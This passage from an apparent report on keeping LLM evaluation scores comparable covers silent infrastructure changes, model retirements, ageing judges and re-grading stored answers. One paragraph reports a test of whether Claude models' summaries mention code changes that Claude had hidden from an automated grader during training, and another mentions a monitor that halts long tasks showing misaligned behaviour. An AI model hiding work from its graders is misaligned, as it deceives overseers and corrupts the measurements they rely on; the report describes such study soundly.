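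### What can change behind a pinned name

Anthropic guarantees that the weights behind a model name stay fixed, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic (the code that picks each word from the model's probabilities) can change. It describes the differences as minor but gives no measurements. It also says that if a previously stable model starts behaving unexpectedly, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause.

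This is more cautious than Anthropic's 2025 documentation, which described models with the same snapshot date as "identical across all platforms" and unchanging. Both statements can be true if "model" means only the weights, but customers can't query the weights alone. On the current page, Anthropic also promises not to update the "configuration" of an existing model name. Since the sampling logic can change, "configuration" must cover less than it appears to.

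OpenAI's changelog contains an example of a disclosed change to models whose names stayed the same. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on September 22, 2026. Three days later, it announced that it had fixed a bug in how both models encoded images, and it advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations. An evaluator who tested gpt-6-sol on images on September 23 and again a week later would have had two scores under the same model name, and the fix could account for part of any improvement.

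In March, when OpenAI fixed a smaller image bug in GPT-5.4, it told customers that some results might improve and that "No action is required." That is good advice for someone running an application, but someone tracking scores over time needs to know about improvements as much as declines. In February, OpenAI had made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster by changing its serving software. It said that the weights were unchanged but did not say that the model's answers would stay the same.

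A host can also change a model's numerical precision. Of the seven hosts in the scorecard, only Together AI publishes each model's precision. Customers of the other six could not tell from the documentation if their host switched from 16-bit to 8-bit weights. Abraham and Bucknall argue that Together AI's practice proves such disclosure is feasible, so the other hosts are choosing not to disclose it.

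Outsiders also can't inspect the system prompts that providers use in production. In *Feature Request*, a forum post asking OpenAI for a dated version of its GPT-5 chat model, a user accepted that the prompt could stay secret as long as it was part of the snapshot and never changed. This is the right priority for comparing scores, because changing the prompt undermines the comparison even if the prompt is public. But if the prompt is secret, customers have to take the provider's word that it has stayed the same.

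Routing is also invisible to API users, as Abraham and Bucknall found no provider whose replies reveal how it routed a request. AWS spreads requests for some Claude models on Bedrock over several regions, so customers have to add a prefix such as "global." or "us." to those models' names. Two requests for one snapshot may therefore run on different machines. Kaplan tested downloadable models and found differences of up to about 3 points between server instances.

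Other components can interrupt a test. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI runs a separate check for signs of misaligned behaviour during some long tasks, and this check can stop a conversation for review. If OpenAI made the check stricter, more test runs might end early, and the model would look less capable if unfinished tasks were counted as failures. The host can also add its own layer, such as Azure's default content filter, and pinning an OpenAI snapshot doesn't hold that layer fixed.

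### Temperature, seeds and fingerprints

Some APIs have settings that make answers more repeatable, such as a temperature of zero or a fixed seed. The seed is a number that sets the starting point for random choices, so requests with the same seed should result in the same choices. OpenAI introduced seeds in November 2023, together with the system fingerprint, a code in each reply that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and other settings that produced it.

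These features reduce variation but don't eliminate it. For *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), OpenAI asked GPT-3.5 Turbo five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with a temperature of zero and the same seed each time. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but only two had identical text. Four matched until the last few words of their final sentence, where three continued with "scientists and engineers" and one with "NASA". The two continuations were probably almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one the model produced.

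The settings still reduced variation. The average distance in meaning between the texts was 0.045, compared with 0.114 for five replies at a temperature of 0.7 without a seed. Microsoft, which offers the same features on Azure, warns in *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)* that it is not uncommon for answers to vary even if the seed and fingerprint match, and that longer answers tend to vary more.

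It isn't clear what a fingerprint covers. OpenAI said it changes whenever the customer changes the request's parameters, but in the Mars example the fingerprint was the same with and without the seed, and at both temperatures. The definition also doesn't mention safety classifiers or hidden prompts, so a classifier could presumably change while the fingerprint stayed the same.

A different fingerprint also doesn't necessarily mean that the provider updated the model between two dates. In *System Fingerprint is different for the same seed and same model*, a customer reported that the fingerprint changed while they were sending identical requests in a loop. One unverified report can't establish how common this is, but a provider that runs several configurations at once would produce this pattern. If last year's replies all had one fingerprint and this year's all have another, the evaluator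 has good reason to look for a change, but can't tell from the fingerprints which component changed or whether it affected the score.

Some of these controls are unavailable on newer models. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra accepts no custom temperature and returns no log-probabilities. These limits also rule out the cheapest of the change-detection methods described earlier. A customer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* noted that OpenAI's newer Responses API has no seed setting and that the older Chat Completions API marks it as deprecated.

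### Names computed from the files

The strongest identifier that Abraham and Bucknall found is Replicate's, which names each version of a model by a content hash. A hash function turns files of any size into a short string, and changing a single bit almost certainly produces a different string. A provider could replace a model without changing the date in its name, but an accurate hash of the new model would differ from the old one. Replicate also keeps older versions available under their hashes, so an evaluator who noted the hash last year can request that version again and, according to Abraham and Bucknall, verify that it is bit-for-bit identical to the one originally tested.

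A hash is stronger evidence when evaluators can download the files and compute it themselves. Otherwise, they have to trust the host to report the hash honestly and to run the files it identifies. A hash also covers only the files used to compute it, so it can't rule out different hardware or a filter placed in front of the model.

A company that keeps its weights secret could still publish a hash of them, since nobody can reconstruct the weights from it. An auditor with access to the company's servers could then check whether the weights in use this year match last year's hash. None of the nine providers in the scorecard offers anything equivalent.

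### The case for changing a live system

Providers have good reasons not to freeze everything around a snapshot. If people find a way past a safety classifier, the provider has to block it, even if that makes evaluation scores less comparable. The image bug in GPT-6 Sol made the product worse for everyone who used it, and a provider that kept every old version of its serving software running would keep the faults in each one. Changes can also give customers faster answers.

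A provider can still announce what it changed and when. OpenAI's three-sentence notice of September 25 named the models, described the fault and told customers which evaluations to repeat. Abraham and Bucknall propose making such notices mandatory. Providers would have to log any change to system prompts, classifiers, routing, tools or computing limits within a fixed period. Larger shifts in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a substantial change in capabilities or refusals would require a new evaluation. They acknowledge that this would raise costs and reduce providers' flexibility, and warn that providers might tune their models to the tests that trigger the obligations.

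The scorecard shows that customers usually couldn't rule out a silent update to a pinned model, but it doesn't show that any took place. Abraham and Bucknall write that they have evidence of unstable behaviour under a snapshot's name, but most of it concerns documented changes to aliases and differences in what hosts disclose. They did not compare a pinned model's answers on two dates. They say that a low score reflects a lack of public evidence, not misconduct. Evidence of a silent update has to come from repeated tests, such as Facchini's two runs of gpt-4.1 a year apart, and even those left the cause unknown.

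### The record to keep

Facchini argues that every API reply should identify the model version that produced it. Until providers offer that in a form customers can verify, evaluators have to compile the best record they can for both the model being tested and the judge.

| Item | What to save for both the model and the judge |
|---|---|
| Identifier | The name requested, the name returned and, for an alias, the snapshot behind it if the provider publishes it |
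| Host | The company that served the model, the API used, any region prefix and any content-filter settings |
| Date | The date and time of each request |
| Parameters | Every setting sent, and the documented default for every setting left out |
| Full prompts | The exact text sent, including system prompts and, for the judge, the rubric with the answer already inserted |
| Raw responses | The complete reply before any parsing, with its fingerprint, token counts and error messages |

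The record should include default settings because providers change them. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI changed how the model processes an image if the customer doesn't specify a level of detail. An evaluator who moved to GPT-5.5 with otherwise identical code would have changed both the model and the default image processing. Providers can also change what a setting means. Since July 30, 2026, requests for OpenAI's "priority" service have automatically used its replacement, Fast mode.

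Evaluators should also save a dated copy of the provider's documentation and changelog, because providers can edit both. Abraham and Bucknall had to consult old copies of web pages in the Internet Archive where a provider's documentation had changed.

A complete record lets an evaluator check old scores against later announcements. Someone who finds a jump in gpt-6-sol's scores on pictures can look up whether the earlier requests came before the fix of September 25, but not if they saved only the model's name and the month. Even a complete record can't reveal a change that the provider never announced.

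## What happens to a series of scores when a pinned version is retired?

Pinning works only while the provider serves the snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, requests to a retired model fail, and researchers lose access to it "for ongoing and comparative studies."

### Notice periods and lifetimes

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, such as its chat models, but previews may get only about two weeks. OpenAI can give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Google states no minimum notice for stable models and a two-week minimum for previews, according to Facchini, who compared providers' policies in October 2026. Google can also announce a retirement without a shutdown date, as it did for the image model gemini-3.1-flash-image.

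Providers don't always keep to these periods. Facchini could compare the promised and actual notice for two models, Mistral's mistral-large-2411 and OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, and both got three months instead of six. OpenAI announced on October 14, 2026, that it would shut down its model on January 14, 2027, and gave no reason for the shorter notice. The promises appear only in documentation, which the providers can edit. None of the contracts that Facchini read guarantees that a particular model will stay available or stay the same.

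Anthropic has kept its promise to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model, but it used to give more. Two notices from the first half of 2025 gave customers about six months, while the five it issued between February and November 2026 gave 60 to 62 days.

The table shows how long some snapshots stay available on their makers' own APIs, counted from the date in the name or, for Gemini, from the release date.

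| Snapshot | Shutdown date | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0314 | March 26, 2026 | 36 months | 6 months |
| claude-3-haiku-20240307 | April 20, 2026 | 25 months | 60 days |
| gemini-2.0-flash | June 1, 2026 | 16 months | 3.5 months |
| claude-opus-4-1-20250805 | August 5, 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | November 30, 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | December 11, 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
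| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | January 14, 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |

The five snapshots from 2025 last between 12 and 21 months. At that rate, a ten-year series would need six to ten judges, even if the evaluator adopted each one on its release day. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 remained available for three years, much longer than the few months Narayanan and Kapoor expected, but no 2025 model in the table lasts nearly that long.

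The replacement a provider recommends can itself be retired within months. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, an earlier copy of the company's list, recommends gpt-5 or gpt-4.1 in place of gpt-4-0314. An evaluator who switched to either when gpt-4-0314 shut down in March 2026 would have to switch again within ten months. The recommendations also change. The earlier copy recommends replacing gpt-5 with gpt-5.6-sol, while the current list recommends gpt-6.1-sol. Two evaluators who used the same judge and followed OpenAI's advice a few months apart could therefore end up with different judges.

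Someone who runs a test once a year may not hear about a retirement in time. OpenAI and Anthropic both email customers who are actively using a model, but a customer who last called it ten months ago may not count as active. OpenAI's API can return a model's shutdown date, so a program could check it every week. A trial request is a useful second check, because the documentation can be wrong. For example, the earlier copy of OpenAI's list shows gpt-4-1106-preview as both shut down in March 2026 and due to shut down in October.

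### Another host, another date

Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to the platforms it runs. Amazon and Google set their own dates for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and for the Google-managed version on Google Cloud. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API on April 20, 2026, but AWS lists the model's Bedrock end date separately, in *Model lifecycle*.

Bedrock's general rules are more generous than Anthropic's. A model stays on Bedrock for at least 12 months after its launch there, and AWS marks it as "Legacy" at least six months before its end date, according to AWS's *模型生命周期*, a Chinese translation of the lifecycle page. But new customers can't use a Legacy model, and existing customers may lose access if they haven't used it for a long time. An evaluator who needs the judge for only one week a year could therefore lose access, though sending it a few requests every month might prevent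 this. These rules may not apply to the newest models, since AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers only models launched on Bedrock before September 7, 2026.

A company can schedule different retirement dates for a model on different platforms. Google shut down gemini-2.0-flash on its Gemini API on June 1, 2026. An old version of Google's *Model versions and lifecycle*, which covers Google Cloud, gave gemini-2.0-flash-001 a retirement date of February 5, 2026, exactly a year after its release, though Google may have postponed that date.

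An evaluator can sometimes extend a series by moving to another host that still serves the model. The move may change the scores, because the new host can run the same weights with different filters or settings. To measure that effect, the evaluator has to grade the same answers on both hosts before the first host retires the model.

### Losing the tested model and losing the judge

If the tested model is retired, any judge can still grade its old answers, but nobody can collect new ones. The evaluator can't ask the model new questions, try a better prompt, or rerun the test to measure how much its score varies by chance. If the evaluator saved only one answer to each question, that variation will stay unknown.

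Many series can continue after this loss, because each model is tested only when it comes out. Losing the judge does more damage to such a series. The old scores still exist, but every new model has to be graded by a different judge. In the invented example with scores of 70 and 74, the old judge's score of 78 for the new answers would be missing. If the old answers were saved, the evaluator could still have the new judge grade them, but could no longer check whether the new judge treats old and new answers equally.

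Retirements affect both the tested models and the judge in Kirgis and colleagues' study of delusional conversations. They tested chatgpt-4o-latest and gpt-5-chat-latest in October 2025, with GPT-5 as the judge. OpenAI shut down the first alias in February 2026 and the second in July, and GPT-5 is due to follow on December 11. After that, nobody will be able to use OpenAI's standard API to hold new conversations with either tested model or to grade new conversations with the same judge. People can still compare the published results with each other, but they can't add a 2027 model without changing the judge.

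Yu and colleagues' comparison of relevance judges will also soon be impossible to repeat. GPT-5 Mini, the newer of the two OpenAI judges discussed earlier, is due to shut down on December 11, 2026, and GPT-4o Mini on January 14, 2027. An evaluator who switched to the newer judge expecting it to last longer would lose access about a month sooner than with the older one.

A judge trained for one task has the same problem if a provider hosts it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models together with their base models. The owner can't simply train another, because OpenAI is phasing out self-serve fine-tuning, and the last existing customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date, but it doesn't guarantee this.

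Providers also retire the tools customers use to run a judge. In June 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its Evals platform, where customers could set up tests and graders, and its reusable prompts, which stored prompt text on OpenAI's servers. Both were due to end on November 30, so anyone who kept a rubric only in a reusable prompt had six months to copy it.

Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated October 21, 2026, and requests to that version return an error if they include it. Models before Claude 4.7 still accept it under earlier versions of the API. An evaluator who has always run claude-opus-4-6 as a judge at a temperature of zero therefore has to keep using an old version of the API as well as an old model.

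### What an old audit still supports

Facchini's study of start-up pitches began in September 2025 as an audit of four models. By September 2026, Google had shut down gemini-2.0-flash, Mistral had retired mistral-large-2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service that Facchini had used. Only gpt-4.1 was still available under the same name and through the same service.

The law can treat such results as valid for longer. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use AI tools in hiring to commission an independent bias audit, and they can rely on one audit for up to a year. The law doesn't cover venture capital, but an employer could build a hiring tool on the same kind of model.

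Facchini ran the same test on each provider's successor model and added a model from Anthropic. All of them offered more money to founders from elite universities, as the four original models had. The preference appeared in all 16 of the study's runs, including repeats. It also appeared with other pitches. Six models each judged six different pitches, and the preference was statistically clear in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. All three exceptions came from gpt-5.6-sol.

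The size and form of the preference did not carry over so well.

| Provider | Gap for the original model | Gap for the successor |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | €12,966 | €24,987 |
| Google | €32,141 | €21,051 |
| DeepSeek | €31,421 | €75,055 |
| Mistral | €24,084 | €19,691 |

Only DeepSeek's change remained significant after correction for all the comparisons in this part of the study. The earlier DeepSeek model funded founders from elite universities 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, among funded founders, offered them about €30,000 more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but offered them only about €9,000 more. Someone who tracked only offers to funded founders would have concluded that the bias had shrunk.

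For Mistral, the gap fell slightly in euros but more than doubled in standard deviations, from 0.23 to 0.51, because the successor's offers varied much less overall. Both results are correct, but an evaluator who can no longer query the old model needs saved copies of the individual offers to work out why they differ.

Retirement also made the comparisons harder to interpret. Facchini could test gpt-4.1 and its successor on the same day because OpenAI still offered both. For Google, DeepSeek and Mistral, the only available results for the original models were a year old. A difference between the old and new models' results could therefore come from the new model or from anything else that changed during the year.

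Facchini concludes that the bias belongs to a class of models, but that the evidence for it belongs to one model and expires when the provider changes or removes that model. "Expires" is a little too strong, because the 2025 audit still describes what those four models did on the day of the test, and it gave good reason to expect their successors to prefer elite universities, which they did. But it can't be used to measure how large the preference is in a model now in use. Whether other biases persist in the same way is an open question, because the study covers one task and Facchini developed the theory after seeing the first two rounds of data.

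Facchini's remedies include auditing several successive models from each provider, which would show whether a finding holds for the whole class, and repeating the audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirect, instead of once a year. For a score series, the best time to repeat the audit is before the old model is retired, so that the evaluator can run both models on the same day.

### Weights that nobody outside can run

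A retired model may still be recoverable. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, for the lifetime of the company according to Facchini's summary of the policy. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point".

For now, outside researchers can't query Claude 3 Haiku or use it as a judge through Anthropic's API, and they can't plan next year's evaluation around a hope that has no date. The commitment still matters because it lets Anthropic restore access later, which would be impossible if it had deleted the weights.

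Even a restored model might not give the same scores as before, because Anthropic would be running the old weights on newer servers, possibly with different safety classifiers and sampling code. Researchers who had saved several answers to each prompt could check for changes by sending the restored model the same prompts and applying Model Equality Testing to the old and new answers. For a judge, they could have it regrade old answers and compare the results with the original grades. An evaluator who expects a judge to be retired could collect several grades for each answer while the judge is still available, to be able to tell later whether any differences are larger than the judge's usual noise.

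### A judge that stays available

An evaluator who downloads an open-weight judge can keep it for as long as they can run it. No provider can withdraw that copy or replace it with a different model under the same name, and other researchers can use the same files. Facchini's theory doesn't apply to such models, because the organisation that relies on the evidence also controls when the model changes.

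This works only if the evaluator keeps a copy and has the hardware to run it. Renting an open-weight judge through an API brings back much of the problem. Together AI removed DeepSeek-V3.1 from its standard service even though the model is open-weight. According to Facchini, Together AI's stated notice period for such removals is two to three weeks, even shorter than OpenAI's or Anthropic's. But customers can still download an open-weight model and run it themselves, or find another host.

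Keeping an open-weight model's files doesn't guarantee that it will always run the same way. The tests by Kaplan and by Gao and colleagues, described earlier, suggest that the same model can behave differently on different servers. An evaluator therefore also has to keep the serving software and numerical precision the same, and re-grade a fixed set of answers after any change of machine. Unlike an API customer, the evaluator knows when such a change happens and can usually undo it.

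Open-weight judges can be about as accurate as commercial ones. In Sunkavalli's study of essay grading, the two Llama judges' scores tracked human scores about as closely as the commercial judges' did. Very small models are riskier. In Yang and colleagues' study, the smallest Qwen3 judge did poorly on deliberately misleading comparisons.

### Can an old judge grade newer models?

A frozen judge may also get worse at grading, because it stays the same while the models it grades keep changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using judges they had trained on answers from one generation of models.

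The questions came from two sets with known answers. DeepScaleR has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions from 14 fields, including law and psychology. Nine open-weight models answered the questions. Four older or smaller models, such as Gemma 2 9B, solved between 17% and 26% of the mathematics problems, and five newer or larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B, solved between 42% and 50%.

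The judge received a question and two answers from the same model, one correct and one incorrect, and had to pick the correct one. Singh and colleagues trained three open-weight models, with 8 to 24 billion parameters, as judges. They trained each model with each of three methods, once on answers from the weaker group and once on answers from the stronger group, which gave nine pairs of judges that differed only in their training answers.

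On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on weaker models' answers were less accurate when grading stronger models. Their nine counterparts trained on stronger models' answers all graded stronger models more accurately than these judges did. The improvement was small with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the judge to imitate good verdicts. It was larger with direct preference optimisation, which trains on both good and bad verdicts, and reached 7.6 percentage points for the largest judge.

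Judges evidently do best on the kind of answers they were trained on. Eight of the nine judges trained on stronger models' answers did better on those answers than on weaker models' answers. If stronger models' mistakes were simply harder to spot, these judges should have done worse on the stronger models' answers too.

This would affect a score series even if the judge itself had not changed. Suppose that a judge classifies 90% of both acceptable and unacceptable answers correctly, and that the share of acceptable answers rises from 60% one year to 80% a few years later. By the formula given earlier, the first score would be 58%. The second would be 74% if the judge stayed as accurate, or 71% if its accuracy on the newer answers fell to 85%. The true gain is 20 points, but the measured gain would be 16 points in the first case and 13 in the second. These figures are invented. Singh and colleagues'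 accuracy figures can't be put straight into the formula, because their judges compare answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

The experiment also simulates the passage of time. The stronger models are generally newer, but some are also much larger. The mathematics problems have definite answers, and a judge of tone or harmfulness has no such answers to rely on. All the judges were specially trained on answers from particular models. A general-purpose model that grades by following a written rubric hasn't had that training, so it may age more slowly or differently.

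Retraining the judge on newer answers makes it more accurate but loses the benefit of a fixed judge. In the experiment, judges trained on stronger models' answers graded weaker models' answers nearly as well as the old judges did, and sometimes better. A new judge can therefore plausibly regrade the whole series, though its verdicts on individual answers may still differ from the old judge's.

Singh and colleagues also tried training the old judge further on new answers instead of training a new judge. They tested this only on the mathematics problems, using direct preference optimisation. For two of the three models, the updated judge graded stronger models' answers about as well as a new judge trained on those answers. On weaker models' answers, the updated judge did better than the new judge for two models and worse for the third.

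New questions cause a similar problem. Nearly all the judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. If a judge was trained on a benchmark's questions, replacing some of them, perhaps because they have leaked, may therefore make the judge less accurate even though the judge itself has not changed.

To detect this kind of ageing, an evaluator has to add human-scored answers from each new generation of models and check whether the judge agrees with people as well on those as on the old ones. Re-scoring the old anchors alone won't reveal it. A frozen judge will give an answer from 2025 about the same score in 2030, so its gap from the human scores will look stable even if it has become much worse at grading current models.

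## What does re-grading stored answers recover, and what does it cost?

An evaluator who loses access to a judge, or stops trusting it, can have a new judge grade the old answers if someone stored them.

### The procedure

1. Store every complete answer with its question, any reference answer that the judge sees, and the record of versions and settings described earlier.
2. Choose the new judge while the old one still works. Fix its snapshot, settings, prompt and parser before seeing how any model scores, so that nobody can tune the judge towards a preferred result.
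3. Have the new judge score all the old and new answers together, in random order. If the provider changes something halfway through, the change will then affect both groups about equally.
4. For an overlap period, grade new models with both judges and publish both series.
5. Mark the change of judge on every chart and table, and keep the old scores available under the old judge's name.

Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log for every test it runs. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Workflow*, a single command can already score a stored log with a different grader model without generating the answers again. By default, it adds the new scores beside the old ones, though users can choose to overwrite them. The command reuses the original scorer unless the user specifies another, so if the judge in that scorer is specified by an alias, it may now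 be a newer snapshot than the one that gave the original scores.

Re-grading removes the difference between judges because one judge now makes all the errors. If t and f, the shares of acceptable and unacceptable answers that it passes, are the same for old and new answers, the formula given earlier implies that a true rise in acceptable answers from α₁ to α₂ will appear as a gain of

(t − f) × (α₂ − α₁).

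With a judge that passes 95% of acceptable answers and 15% of unacceptable ones, a true gain of 10 points would measure as 8 points. The measured gain is too small, but it has the right sign, and none of it comes from a change of judge.

Re-grading can't recover an answer that nobody saved, or the part of an answer that the evaluator's software cut off. It also can't show how a retired model would have answered a new question. If the evaluator adds 200 harder questions this year, the re-graded series can cover only the older questions that all the models answered.

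### A toxicity classifier that changed without notice

The clearest before-and-after figures come from Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that many researchers have used to grade language models. It is a classifier, a simpler kind of grader than a language-model judge. It follows no written rubric and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how toxic a text is, meaning how likely it is to be rude enough to drive people out of a discussion.

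Some of Perspective's updates were silent, unlike the judge replacements in the studies above. Jigsaw retrained the classifier, offered no way to request an earlier version, and told users that it could not notify them of every update. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* by using Perspective to rescore texts that others had scored earlier.

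One source was RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentences from the web, each split into a prompt for a model to continue and the original continuation. Another was HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that covered 37 language models at the time. HELM's main toxicity measure is the share of a model's continuations that score above 0.5.

| Result | Published | Re-scored in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
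| RealToxicityPrompts, prompts labelled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI's text-curie-001 on HELM, toxic share | 0.107 | 0.090 |
| OpenAI's text-curie-001 on HELM, rank | 35th | 23rd |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on HELM, toxic share | 0.101 | 0.101 |
| OpenAI's text-davinci-002 on HELM, rank | 31st | 34th |

About 10,000 prompts lost the toxic label and 232 gained it. The paper reports a net fall of 49%, but its counts give 46%. Many of the lost labels had been mistakes. For example, the words "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" had scored 0.84 and now scored 0.11. Most of the prompts with the largest score increases contained obscenities that the older version had missed. In these cases, re-grading made the old results more accurate as well as more comparable.

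HELM was less than six months old and had scored each model only once, when the model joined the benchmark. Re-scoring changed the share of answers rated toxic for only 13 of the 37 models, but it changed 24 ranks, because a model's rank also depends on other models' scores.

The updates changed the scores of some texts more than others. UDDIA, a method for making a model's output less toxic, came out in late 2022, and its paper took the figures for rival methods from an earlier study. Pozzobon and colleagues re-scored the texts from all the methods. UDDIA's worst-case toxicity (the highest score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Even so, UDDIA looked worse relative to the other methods than before, while another method, DAPT, looked better.

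Re-grading only part of a test can introduce a new error. HELM sorts its prompts into toxic and non-toxic by their original Perspective scores. For Aleph Alpha's luminous-base model, re-scoring only the continuations changed nothing. When the researchers re-scored the prompts as well, the share of toxic continuations after toxic prompts rose from 4.1% to 5.5%, presumably because the updated classifier had moved the milder prompts out of that group. If the old grader was used to select or sort the questions, that step has to be repeated with the new grader too.

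Pozzobon and colleagues could do this only because other researchers had released or shared the texts their models generated. They advise treating scores for unreleased texts as outdated. For a benchmark that keeps adding models, they recommend re-grading a small control set each time, and re-grading every model if the control set's scores have changed. If a model can't be re-graded, the benchmark's maintainers should disclose that or drop the model's results.

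Nobody will be able to re-score text with Perspective after December 31, 2026, its last day according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw offers no help with moving to another service. It stopped handling requests for higher usage limits in February, so researchers with large archives have to finish within their existing limits.

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. They have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets. Researchers will still be able to compare a replacement with Perspective on those snippets, but they won't be able to get Perspective scores for new text.

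### From $62 to $24,000

Li's strong judge costs $0.00156 per call, for a prompt of about 600 tokens and a verdict of about 30. Re-grading 1,000 stored answers from each of 40 models takes 40,000 calls, which would cost about $62 with that judge and about $8 with Li's cheap judge.

The cost depends mostly on how many tokens the judge reads and writes. Li's figure is consistent with prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. The table applies those prices to some other cases, using assumed lengths.

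| What the judge grades | Calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 short answers, once each | 40,000 | $62 |
| The same answers, three times each | 120,000 | $187 |
| The same answers once, with 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each verdict | 40,000 | $542 |
| 40,000 agent transcripts of 100,000 tokens, once each | 40,000 | $8,014 |
| The same transcripts, three times each | 120,000 | $24,043 |

Cost is no reason to avoid re-grading short answers. A programme that added 40 models a year and re-graded its whole archive every year would make 2.2 million calls in ten years and pay about $3,400. Agent transcripts would cost more to re-grade, because each one records every command the model ran and its output, and can easily be a hundred times as long as a chat answer.

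Repeated scoring helps detect small differences. *From weeks to a day*, by Saberidokht, reports that the same judge's scores at Airbnb move by about 1% between runs on the same data, while the real improvements the company looks for are often only 1% to 3%. Grading everything several times was too expensive, so Airbnb stores each grade and reuses it when the same answer comes up with the same judge configuration. This saves many calls because more than half of the outputs from its candidate models were identical.

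Such a store of grades can mix two judges under one name in a score series. If the configuration identifies the judge by an alias, the store will keep returning the old snapshot's grades after the alias has moved, while the new snapshot grades new answers. The evaluator should file each grade under the judge's snapshot and the date, and never reuse old grades in a re-grading run.

Human graders cost far more than language-model judges. Paying two people $40 an hour to each spend five minutes on each of 1,000 short answers would cost about $6,700, over a hundred times as much as the judge's 40,000 verdicts. If each answer were a transcript that took an hour to read, the two people would cost $80,000.

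### Running the old models again

Developers often compare a new model with the latest versions of earlier ones instead of re-grading stored answers. OpenAI does this in the safety report on its August update to GPT-5.6, as it did in its GPT-5.5 report and the GPT-5.4 report mentioned earlier. In the August report, OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and datasets change over time, so scores from earlier reports that are missing from the new table should "generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new results.

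Scoring the latest versions of the models requires new answers, so it means re-running the evaluation rather than re-grading stored answers. Re-running suits customers choosing between today's models, and it lets the developer add new questions. But an older model may have changed since its launch. Suppose it scored 0.95 at launch and 0.92 in a later table. The fall could come from a stricter grader, an updated model or chance. Re-grading the launch answers would isolate the grader's effect, and it would still be possible after the developer retired the model.

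Anthropic also compares new models with earlier ones. In one test of Claude Sonnet 5.5, it took records of training sessions in which Claude had hidden code changes from the automated grader, asked Sonnet 5.5 to summarise the work, and counted how often the summary mentioned the hidden changes. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned them 96.2% of the time, about as often as Opus 5.5 and more often than the other Claude models tested. Later models can be given the same records, but their scores will be comparable with the 96.2% only if whatever counts the mentions stays the same.

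Published scores sometimes change without re-grading, because the original figures were wrong. In September 2025, Anthropic corrected the figures for a coding test in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4. The correct figures had already appeared four weeks earlier in its report on Opus 4.1, so the two documents disagreed until the correction. The card now opens with a dated note of what changed, and a re-graded series needs the same kind of note.

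### Scoring old exam papers again

The National Assessment of Educational Progress has human scorers mark pupils' written answers. NCES, the US education statistics agency that runs it, also has current scorers re-mark a pool of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the two sets of marks, which it calls trend scoring. In 2020, for example, scorers re-marked nine-year-olds' reading answers from 2012, according to NCES's *Score Range and Percentage of Exact Agreement for the Constructed-Response Items*.

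The comparison uses a paired t-test. For each question, the scoring supervisor divides the average difference between new and old marks by its standard error. NCES's *t statistics* requires the result to lie between −1.5 and 1.5. Otherwise the scorers stop until a trainer and the supervisor agree on a remedy, usually discussing sample answers or retraining the scorers. NCES estimates that, with many answers, this strict limit wrongly flags about 15% of differences as unacceptable.

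Trend scoring works in the opposite direction to re-grading. NCES keeps the old marks and gets the new scorers to apply the old standard. An evaluator could imitate this by rewriting a new judge's prompt until its grades matched the old judge's, but the new judge would then reproduce the old one's mistakes.

When evaluators re-grade only a sample, the way they choose it can create a false shift in the pass rate. Suppose a judge passed 800 of 1,000 answers and failed 200, and that the same judge would change 20 passes to fails and 20 fails to passes if it graded them all again. The overall pass rate would stay at 80%. Now suppose the evaluator re-grades 100 of the passes and 100 of the fails, to have enough of each. On average, 2.5 passes will become fails and 10 fails will become passes. The pass rate in the sample rises from 50% to nearly 54%, so an unchanged judge appears to have become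 more lenient.

Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, analyse this problem for the testing organisation ETS and note that it also arises when a revised scoring program replaces an old one. They group the answers by original mark and, within each group, compare the new marks with a second set given on the first occasion. They then combine the results, weighting each group by how common its original mark was. Evaluators can do the same if they had the old judge grade some answers twice. Re-grading a random sample, or every answer, also avoids the problem. Donoghue and Sgammato say that if scoring has changed too much, testers may have to treat a question as new or drop it.

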